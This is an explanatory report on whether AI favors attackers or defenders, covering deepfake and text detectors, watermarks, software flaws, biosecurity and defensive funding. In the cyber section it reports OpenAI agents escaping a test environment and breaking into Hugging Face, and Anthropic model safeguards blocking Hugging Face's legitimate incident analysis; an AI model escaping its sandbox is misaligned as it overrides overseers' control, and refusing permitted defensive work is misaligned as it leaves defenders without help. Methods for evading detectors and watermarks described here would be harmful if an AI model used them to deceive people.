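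The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion and of all online crime at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have scaled up the reported losses to allow for victims who never complain. If so, the $6.3 billion is not separate evidence about AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues similarly found little systematic data on how common or severe harm from AI-generated content is, though they considered such harm well documented.

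### Why detectors fail on new fakes

To build a detector, a developer collects real and fake recordings, labels them and trains a neural network to tell them apart. The developer doesn't specify which differences the network should use. It may pick up a blurred edge where a new face meets the original head, or a faint regular pattern in a cloned voice, but the next generator may leave no such trace. The network may also have learned an incidental feature of the training data, such as all the fakes being short clips of one person facing the camera.

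Researchers often score detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake (or machine-written text) a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine item (or human-written text). Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on material that people had come across online in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Much of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists. The collection had 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. A team of seven looked for the original source of each item and for signs such as lips out of step with the words, and excluded items it could not settle. The first two columns of scores below average three open-source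 detectors for each medium:

| Medium | AUROC on older tests | AUROC on 2024 material | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

Detectors that had been nearly perfect in the laboratory did little better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report that AUROC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the scores they list for the three video detectors give an average fall of about 41%.

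After retraining on 60% of the new material, the same detectors did much better on the remaining audio and somewhat better on the remaining video. The 2024 fakes were therefore detectable, but the original detectors had not been trained on anything like them. Because the training and test material came from the same year, the result doesn't show how well the retrained detectors would do on fakes from later generators. Defenders may have to collect and label new fakes every time a generator changes, and each change opens a new window of vulnerability until they do.

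Attackers can also exploit known weaknesses in detectors without a better generator. Background music lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18%, mostly because they missed more fakes. Video detectors did much worse when only some faces in a clip were fake, since most of them classify the whole clip as either real or manipulated.

The test was harder than everyday use in one respect, because people tend to submit material they cannot judge for themselves. However, the audio scores probably overstate how well commercial products performed. If the team could not trace a recording, it labeled the recording fake only when at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the labels depended partly on the same kind of product that was being tested.

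Even a cautious detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections when fakes are rare. The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. But most images in the collection were fake, and these figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the genuine ones. If only one image in 1,000 were fake, as might be true of a large photo-sharing site, the detector would flag roughly 15 genuine images for every fake it caught.

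### Results since 2024

Later work has done more to help free detectors catch up with commercial ones than to improve the best detectors. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) re-examines a simple open-source image detector that had scored only 63% on the 2024 collection, and reports that such detectors can perform nearly as well as commercial ones. The best commercial detector scored only 82% on those images.

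*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (July 2026) reviews several tests in which deepfake detectors performed poorly. On Chameleon, a set of images that had fooled people, the accuracy of leading detectors fell close to chance. In another test, simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. Audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes and blinded tests of public detection sites found both less reliable than their laboratory scores suggested. The paper comes from developers of a continuously updated detector, who have a reason to stress how quickly other detectors go out of date, but other people ran the tests it cites.

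Text detectors have a different problem, because an attacker can easily reword a text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had a second AI model paraphrase machine-written passages up to five times. One detector caught 99% of passages written by Llama 2 before paraphrasing, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written passages, but caught only 48% after five rounds. Another detector's catch rate fell from 77% to 43%. These models are now old, and newer detectors may well be better, but the models available for paraphrasing are better too.

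### A limit on detection

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and machine output. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text belongs to the set and the probability that a human's does. It is 0 if humans and machines write every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same text.

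A detector flags some texts and passes the rest. By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and a school accepts false accusations against 1% of honest students, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine-written essays.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged. The whole square has an area of 1. The limit on flagging cuts off a triangle in the upper left corner whose two short sides are each 1 − TV, so

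**AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2**

With TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 would require a TV of at least 0.55. The same limit applies to voices and video, since the proof uses nothing specific to text.

The proof is sound, but it matters only if TV becomes small. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models improve. In one of their experiments, larger networks imitated an artificial language more closely. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to human web text. Real language has too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so they sorted all words and word fragments into five groups and compared only the patterns of groups. This simplification can only hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger. Chatbots also learn to give helpful answers in a particular style, which need not bring them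 closer to ordinary human writing. But an attacker could train a model specifically to imitate people.

### When more samples help

The limit applies to a single sample. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector can often examine many samples from the same source, and that with enough of them it can detect any difference, however small. The number of independent samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so if TV halves, the detector needs about four times as many.

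Suppose 60% of machine-written posts contain a certain habit of phrasing, compared with 40% of human posts, and the two don't otherwise differ. TV is then 0.2. Checking one post for the habit gives an AUROC of only 0.6, but counting the habit across 25 independent posts gives about 0.93, and across 100 posts more than 0.99. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, using two passages instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97, though the machine text came from GPT-2.

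This reply is convincing for a social media account with hundreds of posts, especially when a platform is looking for networks of automated accounts. It is much less convincing for a single email or a short phone call. A long text or video gives the detector more data, but neighboring sentences and frames resemble each other, so they help less than the same number of independent samples would. An account that mixes human and machine posts is even harder to detect. Even where the method works, a fraud victim may have paid before the detector has enough samples.

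### Watermarks and records of origin

A generator's developer can avoid the limit by deliberately making its output different. In one common *watermark* for text, the model uses a secret rule and the preceding word to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before choosing each new word, and is more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green words. In 200 words of human text, about 100 would be green by chance, and the probability of 140 or more is less than one in ten million.

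Watermarking of this kind has detected 99.8% of machine text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text. But in one of the tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing reduced the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters judged that 70% of the paraphrased passages preserved the content well. The researchers also queried the model many times and learned enough of the secret rule to write text that the detector wrongly attributed to the model. A criminal could do this to make a developer seem responsible for abusive text.

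A watermark can still expose careless attackers, as Google's SynthID did with the fake recruiters who approached cryptocurrency companies. But attackers can choose a generator that doesn't add watermarks, or run an open-weight model and remove the watermarking from its code. The absence of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that something is real.

*Signed records of origin* help people verify genuine files instead of detecting fakes. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it was changed. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if the file or its record changes. Technology and media companies together developed C2PA, a standard that works this way. A better generator doesn't help an attacker forge the signature, so this defense need not weaken as deepfakes improve.

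Much genuine material lacks a signed provenance record. Screenshots don't preserve the record, some websites strip it from uploads, and most old photographs never had one. Until nearly all genuine material carries a signature, people can't treat unsigned material as suspicious. A valid signature also doesn't prove that a scene was real, because someone can point a camera that signs its files at a fake shown on a screen.

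The European Union's AI Act makes some labeling compulsory. Companies that provide generators of synthetic sound, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognize it. Organizations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, and a similar duty covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026, although the European Commission later proposed more time for generators already on sale. The rules could make honest uses of AI much easier to recognize, but they will do little against fraud like the one at Arup because criminals have no reason to comply.

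### Call-backs and payment delays

The Arup employee eventually discovered that the call was fake by contacting the company, without using a detector. A *call-back rule* requires staff to make that check before they pay, using a phone number the company already has on file. It works equally well against perfect and poor deepfakes, because the attacker has to control the real executive's phone as well as imitate a face. Families can make the same check when a relative seems to call in distress.

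Confirming each payment by phone adds a few minutes, but staff have to do it even when someone senior tells them not to. Fraudsters know this, and calling a transaction "confidential" gives them a good excuse to tell staff not to ask anyone else. The check is useless if the employee calls a number from the fraudster's message.

Delaying a payment gives people time to have second thoughts. Arup's 15 transfers averaged $1.7 million each, so holding even the first few could have saved most of the money if someone had used the time to check. Since October 2024, British payment companies have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Long delays on every payment would be a serious nuisance to businesses, so it makes sense to reserve them for large sums and new recipients.

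Neither defense fits most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. About 74% of that money was lost in cases involving cryptocurrency, where often no bank can stop or reverse the final transfer. A bank could still delay the earlier payment with which the victim buys the cryptocurrency. But victims of investment fraud have no real executive to call, and they often believe in the scheme for weeks while a fake website shows them growing profits, so a three-day delay may only postpone the loss.

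## Which imbalances pass and which last

As deepfakes improve, a detector may eventually stop working, but a call-back rule still works. It would help to know in advance which defenses can catch up for good. The best-known theory is in Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, which examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Better AI has much the same effect as extra investment, because each side can do more with the same budget.

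### When more investment helps defenders

Some researchers argue that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a country that walls off half of its border gets almost no protection, because an invader can go around the wall. If the country spends twice as much and walls off the whole border, it gets far more than twice the protection.

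Software flaws follow the same pattern in their model. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, both at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

**zero-days = A × (N − D) / N**

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days for attackers |
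|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

An AI tool that doubles the number of flaws both attackers and defenders find can help either side. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds them independently and at random. If the tool raises each side's total from 10 to 20, attackers gain an average of seven zero-days, or flaws that defenders haven't found. But attackers have no zero-days left if the tool raises each total from 50 to 100, because defenders have then found every flaw.

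Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers one point must be able to stop nearly any attack there. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. If the defender invests less than that, the attacker must be likely to find a gap. An attack must do real damage if it gets through at any point, and fail if it is stopped at all of them.

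Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about covering every point. A warship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. If the ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. If both sides then build ten times as many, the number that reach the ship rises from 2.5 out of 10 to 25 out of 100.

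### A pool of flaws that refills

The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers change most programs all the time. We can treat the undiscovered flaws as a pool that new code fills and repairs drain. If defenders find and fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month, the pool settles at

**long-run number of flaws = new flaws per month / share fixed per month**

A hypothetical program has 1,000 flaws, and defenders fix 5% of those remaining each month. If new code adds 10 flaws a month, the total falls to about 430 after two years and eventually settles at 200. If new code adds 50 a month, the total stays at 1,000 and the attackers' advantage persists. AI can change both the share of flaws fixed and the number added. If it doubles both in the first case, the total still settles at 200.

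Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the queue of flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed. The queue grows whenever defenders find flaws faster than staff can repair them, as has happened with Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers. Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems in which AI made discovery eight times faster. The risk score was 0.66 when repair capacity was doubled and 0.83 when the links between systems were weakened by 60%. According to the abstract, isolating systems can work better than faster repair in networks with a few central hubs, but the simulation used such a network and faster repair worked better. The simulation's settings don't come from real companies, so neither ranking deserves much confidence.

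### Are there few enough flaws to run out?

Fixing a flaw noticeably reduces what attackers can find only if flaws are sparse. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether they are. Eric Rescorla's study of two web servers found that people kept discovering flaws at a roughly steady rate, as if the pool were not shrinking. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's study of 15 OpenBSD releases over seven and a half years suggests that old code does get safer, but slowly. Reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent, though the median flaw had survived for at least 2.6 years.

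Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos also wrote a program that adds five new flaws to itself every time it runs. This proves that the number of possible flaws has no limit, but not how many flaws ordinary programs contain. They cite estimates that attackers exploit fewer than 6% of published flaws. Defenders might therefore fix all the flaws that attackers use long before they fix every flaw, unless attackers turn to ones they now ignore.

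The best historical data on secret flaws come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study of 207 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only 5.7% of the group's flaws.

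In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the share of attackers' flaws that defenders also find is D/N. A figure of 5.7% a year would put defenders in the part of the table where more effort by both sides helps attackers. But that assumes everyone searches at random, and Ablon notes that rediscovery could be rare either because flaws are plentiful or because these particular flaws were hard to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the study measured public disclosure, not secret rediscovery by rival spies. A seller of exploits interviewed for Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average life of an exploit much lower, at about a year.

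AI tools may duplicate each other's findings more often than people did. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), the security company AISLE tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that its own AI system had already found. The best model rediscovered 65 of them in four attempts, and the ten models together found 85. The researchers told the models which files to examine, and every flaw was one that AI could find, so two independent searches of a whole program would overlap less.

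Defenders would benefit if both sides found more of the same flaws. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws at random, attackers get an average of 25 zero-days (flaws the defenders missed), but if 80% of the attackers' discoveries match the defenders', they get only 10. Defenders get this benefit only if they search and fix the flaws first. If they wait, an attacker can find the flaws with a cheap model.

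Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, is much more optimistic. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, he called defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all". The evidence in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is the jump in fixes after the team switched to Mythos Preview. That jump shows the earlier search had missed many defects, but before concluding that few remain, we would want to see the number of fixes fall over several releases while the search stayed at least as good.

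### Will attackers keep an advantage in cyberspace?

The National Academies hope that defenders will eventually gain the advantage because they know their own networks. With one up-to-date picture of the whole system, AI could continuously check settings, find and repair flaws, and look for intruders. An attacker would find it hard to get the same information.

Lennart Maschmeyer of Georgia Tech also predicts that attackers' advantage will pass, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. He thinks attackers need creativity and deception, which AI does badly, while defenders need fast detection, which it does well. Attackers benefit for now because many defenders are slow to adopt AI. His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took 17,600 actions in four days, and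 Hugging Face's AI agents helped detect the intrusion quickly.

The agents still got in, so the case is better evidence that AI attackers are easy to notice than that they are easy to stop. Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to investigate because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its analysis, and it had to use Chinese open-weight models instead. Maschmeyer's claim that AI is bad at deception is doubtful for phishing, though fooling someone by email is easier than hiding in a network for months.

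Cost could give attackers a lasting advantage. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think tank report, argues that the best AI may become too expensive for defenders to use everywhere, while an attacker can concentrate it on one target. If a thorough search for flaws costs $10,000 per program, a company with 500 programs would pay $5 million to search them all, but an attacker could search one for $10,000. This argument is strongest for custom software, because the maker of a program used by thousands of companies can search it once for all of them. Cheap models weaken the argument, since three of them found 70 of AISLE's 95 flaws for $66.

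A second reason is that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI. If an attacking agent fails nine times out of ten, its operator can keep trying, but a defending agent that shuts down the wrong server one time in ten may do more harm than the attackers. Defenders' disadvantage here would shrink if AI became more reliable. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which offensive AI also makes defensive AI less effective. In the model, this effect grows with how much defenders have invested in AI, so wider adoption may not end the attackers' advantage.

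Lohn collected nine arguments for an advantage to each side and 44 ways in which AI might affect cyber conflict, but found no single answer. Counting arguments can't settle the matter, because a defender's knowledge of its own network might outweigh several smaller disadvantages. A summary of the analysis by CSET, Lohn's research center at Georgetown University, says defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does their work reliably and they keep up with new discoveries. The curl, PaperCut and Glasswing cases suggest that many defenders don't yet meet those conditions. Large companies such as Mozilla may reach the point where AI favors defenders while small organizations remain exposed for years.

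### Technologies that might always favor destruction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much worse possibility in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,000 attackers.

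Bostrom argues that if a black ball exists, which he doesn't claim, the world might survive only with extremely effective policing, probably including mass surveillance, and much stronger global governance. Critics object that such powers could themselves lead to permanent tyranny, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. Another objection is that inventions aren't independent draws, because an earlier invention can make a later one harmless. This is a good objection only if defenders have time to invent a countermeasure before the weapon spreads.

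Biology is the field most often proposed as having a lasting imbalance in favor of attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biosecurity already favors offense and that AI may tilt it further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains why better models might not be enough to protect defenders. While AI is improving, well-funded defenders can use stronger models than most attackers have. Once AI performance in a field nears a ceiling, attackers catch up, and the outcome depends on whether the field itself favors attack.

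But a contagious virus may be easier to contain than that argument suggests, because defenders only have to block enough transmission to make an outbreak shrink. With enough investment, they could do this well enough that further attacks wouldn't cause a pandemic. The care home trials don't show that clean air can achieve this, and blocking transmission between people wouldn't help against agents that don't spread that way.

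### Skill and strategy

Some political scientists doubt that a technology has an offense-defense balance apart from the people using it. Glaser and Kaufmann proposed their cost ratio partly to answer critics who said nobody could define or measure the balance. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021), Blagden revisited whether technology, geography and human factors add up to a meaningful balance. Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that the balance in cyberspace depends mainly on how skillfully organizations manage complex technology, and that sweeping claims about it are therefore misguided.

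Garfinkel and Dafoe's own historical examples support this objection. In 1940 Germany avoided the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, by attacking through Belgium. In 1944 the Allies spread false information about where they would land, so German commanders had to divide their forces among many possible beaches. In both cases the value of the defender's investment depended on strategy. The ground invasion model leaves this out because both sides in it distribute their forces as well as possible.

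The objection is a good reason not to use the theory as a forecast. A hospital and a browser maker can have the same flaw and the same AI model but very different chances of fixing the flaw in time. The theory is still useful for asking whether a competent defender could ever close a gap, because that doesn't depend on how many defenders are competent today.

### Comparing the fields

An imbalance is *passing* if defenders can close it and keep it closed, *recurring* if new versions keep reopening it, and *lasting* if no available defense could protect most targets. The table classifies the main cases using four questions, and these classifications are judgments rather than measurements.

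| Weakness | Can defenders remove it? | Can they check success cheaply? | Who must act? | Can one attack cause irreversible harm? | Likely course | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in maintained software | Mostly, with memory-safe languages | Largely, using the compiler | Developers | Sometimes | Passing, over many years | Medium |
| Other flaws in maintained software | One at a time, while new code adds more | Not reliably | Developers, then users | Sometimes | Recurring | High |
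| Devices that nobody can update | Only by replacing them | Yes | Every owner | Sometimes | Lasting until replacement | High |
| Redesigned proteins that escape DNA screening | For known design tools | Partly, with test orders | Every DNA supplier | Yes | Recurring | Medium |
| New pandemic viruses | Not yet | No, trials take months or years | Governments, companies and the public | Yes | Lasting for now | Low |
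| Deepfakes in a single recording | Perhaps never by detection alone | Only for known generators | Platforms and individuals | Sometimes | Recurring, perhaps lasting | Medium |
| Payment fraud by fake executives | Largely, with call-backs | Yes | Each company | Rarely | Passing where companies adopt the rule | Medium |
| A large nuclear missile attack | No | No | A few governments | Yes | Lasting | High |

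Whether an imbalance passes depends most on whether defenders can remove the weakness. How easy a defense is to check and how few people must act mainly affect how soon the imbalance passes. Formal verification, for example, does well on checking, but for now it can remove flaws only from small programs. Call-backs are easy to check, but every company has to adopt them separately.

Deepfakes fail a different condition of Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory than missiles do. A platform could cover every point by running a detector on every upload. But if fakes become nearly indistinguishable from genuine recordings, even the best detector can't reliably stop the ones it checks. Confidence is only medium because nobody knows how close generators will come to making fakes indistinguishable.

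Irreversible harm reduces the number of gaps people can tolerate, though it doesn't make each gap last longer. Companies can lose money to a new kind of fraud, learn from it and change their payment rules. But if a dangerous DNA order gets through during a brief gap in screening, updating the software later won't retrieve the virus. A short recurring gap in biology may therefore be more dangerous than a permanent one in deepfake detection.

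The pandemic row is the least certain because it depends on when AI uplift arrives and how well respirators and cleaner air work at scale. Successful trials of these defenses could move new viruses from "lasting" to "recurring", since some agents would probably still get past them. The nuclear judgment is firmer because governments have spent decades trying to build missile defenses and still have none that could stop a large attack.

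## Speeding up defense on purpose

Successful trials of respirators and air cleaning could improve defenses against new viruses, but only if someone funds the trials before a dangerous virus appears. Funding them early would be an example of differential development, which means deliberately developing protection before the danger arrives. Supporters of this approach disagree about how much to delay dangerous technology and who should control the protection.

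### From Bostrom to d/acc

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002. He thought bans on commercially valuable technologies would usually fail, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, protective gear and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that Bostrom also recommended surveillance and superintelligent AI, because they might reduce many other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective.

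Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made the idea more practical by starting from one specific risk, considering the technologies that affect it, and looking for those whose timing a funder or regulator can change. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, based partly on that work, describes the protective technologies they have in mind. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing, like the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, leave it unchanged but reduce the harm. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, like solar panels in place of coal. Solar power is also good evidence that acceleration can work. After years of costly research, the price of panels fell by about 20% each time total shipments doubled.

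Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added the political condition that protection should not depend on giving more power to a central authority, because that authority may be careless or abusive. He called his position *d/acc*, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. His essay "My techno-optimism" was a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). The surveillance that Bostrom recommended would not meet Buterin's condition. Project Glasswing fits the proposal of Sandbrink and colleagues quite well but fits d/acc badly, because one company decided who got the model first. Buterin's essay inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a program for companies building defensive technology, according to 80,000 Hours.

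In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) answers the criticism he found most convincing, that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, too soon for society to build all these defenses. His main answer is legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them each week. He considers both measures stopgaps, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what needs a supercomputer today.

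### Adaptation buffers and societal adaptation

Toner's argument for adaptation buffers depends on distinguishing the frontier from a fixed level of capability. Governments can track the few companies that train the most advanced models. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

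She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, and researchers can forecast a dangerous capability so that preparation starts earlier. In the invented example from the first section, the buffer lasts from month 0, when the capability first exists, to month 6, when attackers get it. A good forecast could start the buffer months before month 0 without restricting anyone's access to AI.

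*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what society could do with that time. It distinguishes *adaptation*, which reduces the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread, from measures that change which capabilities exist or spread. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

Adaptation can work at several points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write phishing messages to an arms manufacturer. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by hiding employees' contact details. *Defense* makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by giving very few people access to sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards. For instance, if the company had already mixed false documents in with the real ones, buyers couldn't trust the stolen files.

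Each of these reduces one term in the formula for expected harm: avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defense the uncovered share, and remedy the damage per success. Remedies are easy to overlook because they don't shorten the window. But if backup power halves the damage from each successful attack on a hospital, it reduces expected harm as much as preventing half of those attacks. Remedies may matter most where prevention is weak. Bernardi and colleagues note, for example, that a government can rerun an election in an extreme case of manipulation, even if nobody could detect the fakes in time.

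"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. It defines *resilience* as a society's capacity to keep doing this. Knowing about a risk isn't enough to complete the cycle. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

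### Comparing delay with faster deployment

People who want to narrow a window of vulnerability have four main options. They can delay the dangerous capability, give defenders earlier access to it, invent defenses sooner, or deploy existing defenses faster. The table applies each one to the invented example and counts successful attacks between months 6 and 13, when the original window was open:

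| Measure | Change to the invented example | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attackers start in month 6; rollout takes 12 months from month 1 | about 25 |
| Earlier access for defenders | Defense works in month 0 | 20 or 21 |
| Earlier invention | Defense works two months sooner, before the capability exists | about 16 |
| Delay | Attackers start two months later | about 14 |
| Longer delay | Attackers start four months later | about 6 |
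| Faster deployment | Rollout takes 10 months | about 18 |
| Much faster deployment | Rollout takes 6 months | about 8 |

If attackers are delayed by two months, they start in month 8, when the defense covers 52.5% of targets. The uncovered share then falls from 47.5% to 10%, averaging 28.75%, so about 14 of the 50 remaining attempts succeed. If attackers instead start in month 6 but the rollout takes six months rather than twelve, coverage is 75% when they start and reaches 90% in month 7. They succeed about 1.75 times in the first month and once in each of the next six, for a total of about eight.

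Halving the rollout prevents more attacks than the two-month delay, but it means finishing six months sooner. Cutting the rollout by only two months would leave about 18 successful attacks. To match the delay, defenders would have to finish a little over three months sooner. The delay is so effective here because it removes the earliest attempts.

Different assumptions about the attackers can reverse this order. If they prepare while they wait, then make all 70 attempts in the remaining five months, about 20 would succeed despite the delay, more than if defenders had cut two months from the rollout. Delay also works badly if defenders do little with the time. If coverage stayed at zero, every target would still be open when attackers got access.

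The example leaves out costs, so it can't show which measure is the best use of money, but it does show that the measures work well together. A two-month delay combined with a six-month rollout would leave only five successful attacks, because coverage would reach its maximum before attackers could start.

### The slowest step in each field

In widely used commercial software, the slowest step is usually installing the patch, so automatic updates and shared firewall rules help most. In open-source projects, the delay often comes earlier, when volunteers have to check and fix the flaws AI finds. Giving more defenders access to a flaw-finding model could add to the volunteers' backlog, so paying maintainers and reviewers would probably help more.

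The slow steps in making a vaccine come after its design, so earlier access to AI helps little. Preparing for whole virus families beforehand helps more, and means inventing part of the defense sooner. Respirators need to be deployed faster, and far-UVC light still needs successful trials. Delaying offensive capabilities is especially valuable in biology because several defenses are years from wide use and a single attack could do irreversible harm.

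The slowest step for deepfake detectors is collecting examples from each new generator. The company that makes the generator could give defenders those examples before release. This won't work for a criminal's private generator, and it can't overcome the mathematical limit on detection. The slow step in preventing fraud by fake executives is persuading each company to adopt a call-back rule. Banks or insurers could speed this up by requiring one.

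### Who is paying for defense

The largest recent commitment to deployment comes from OpenAI. On September 3, 2026, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for organizations that protect essential services. The commitment covers training, technical support, partnerships and subsidized access to OpenAI's cyber models. It will start with American operators and expand abroad later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

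That approach suits small organizations better than a scanner alone because it includes training and support. But part of the $1 billion is discounted use of OpenAI's own products, which may cost the company much less to provide than it charges customers. The program is also too new for anyone to know how many hospitals or utilities it will make safer.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, has a separate resilience program. In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It planned to spend at least $1 billion on all its work in 2026, up from about $7.6 million in 2024. Zaremba, who leads the resilience program, introduced it in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The program began with more than $130 million in grants, according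 to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), a weak source for the exact figure. Those grants also cover AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people, so the amount for biological and cyber defense is smaller.

Britain's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems themselves safe. It has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, and typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This research could prevent some dangerous uses of AI, but it won't help schools install security patches.

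DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a much smaller program, has clearer results. By March 2026, its finalists had found 83 flaws and earned extra prizes averaging $10,000 per flaw, although finding a flaw does not mean that every user has the fix.

Government funding for biological defense has been less reliable. The proposed cut to the CDC's wastewater monitoring system would remove about $100 million a year, equal to roughly three-quarters of the foundation's initial resilience grants for all fields.

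### Objections to choosing defenses in advance

A defensive tool can make attacks easier, as the penetration testing kit ARTEX did. Earlier automated tools turned out better for defenders. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and that anyone can download them. Fuzzers still became a core part of defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

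A flaw-finding tool helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws it finds. A company with its own source code and enough engineers gets more from such a tool than an outsider does. A school with an old server may get nothing from it, while the same tool helps someone attack the server. Respirators and memory-safe languages are safer investments because they offer attackers very little.

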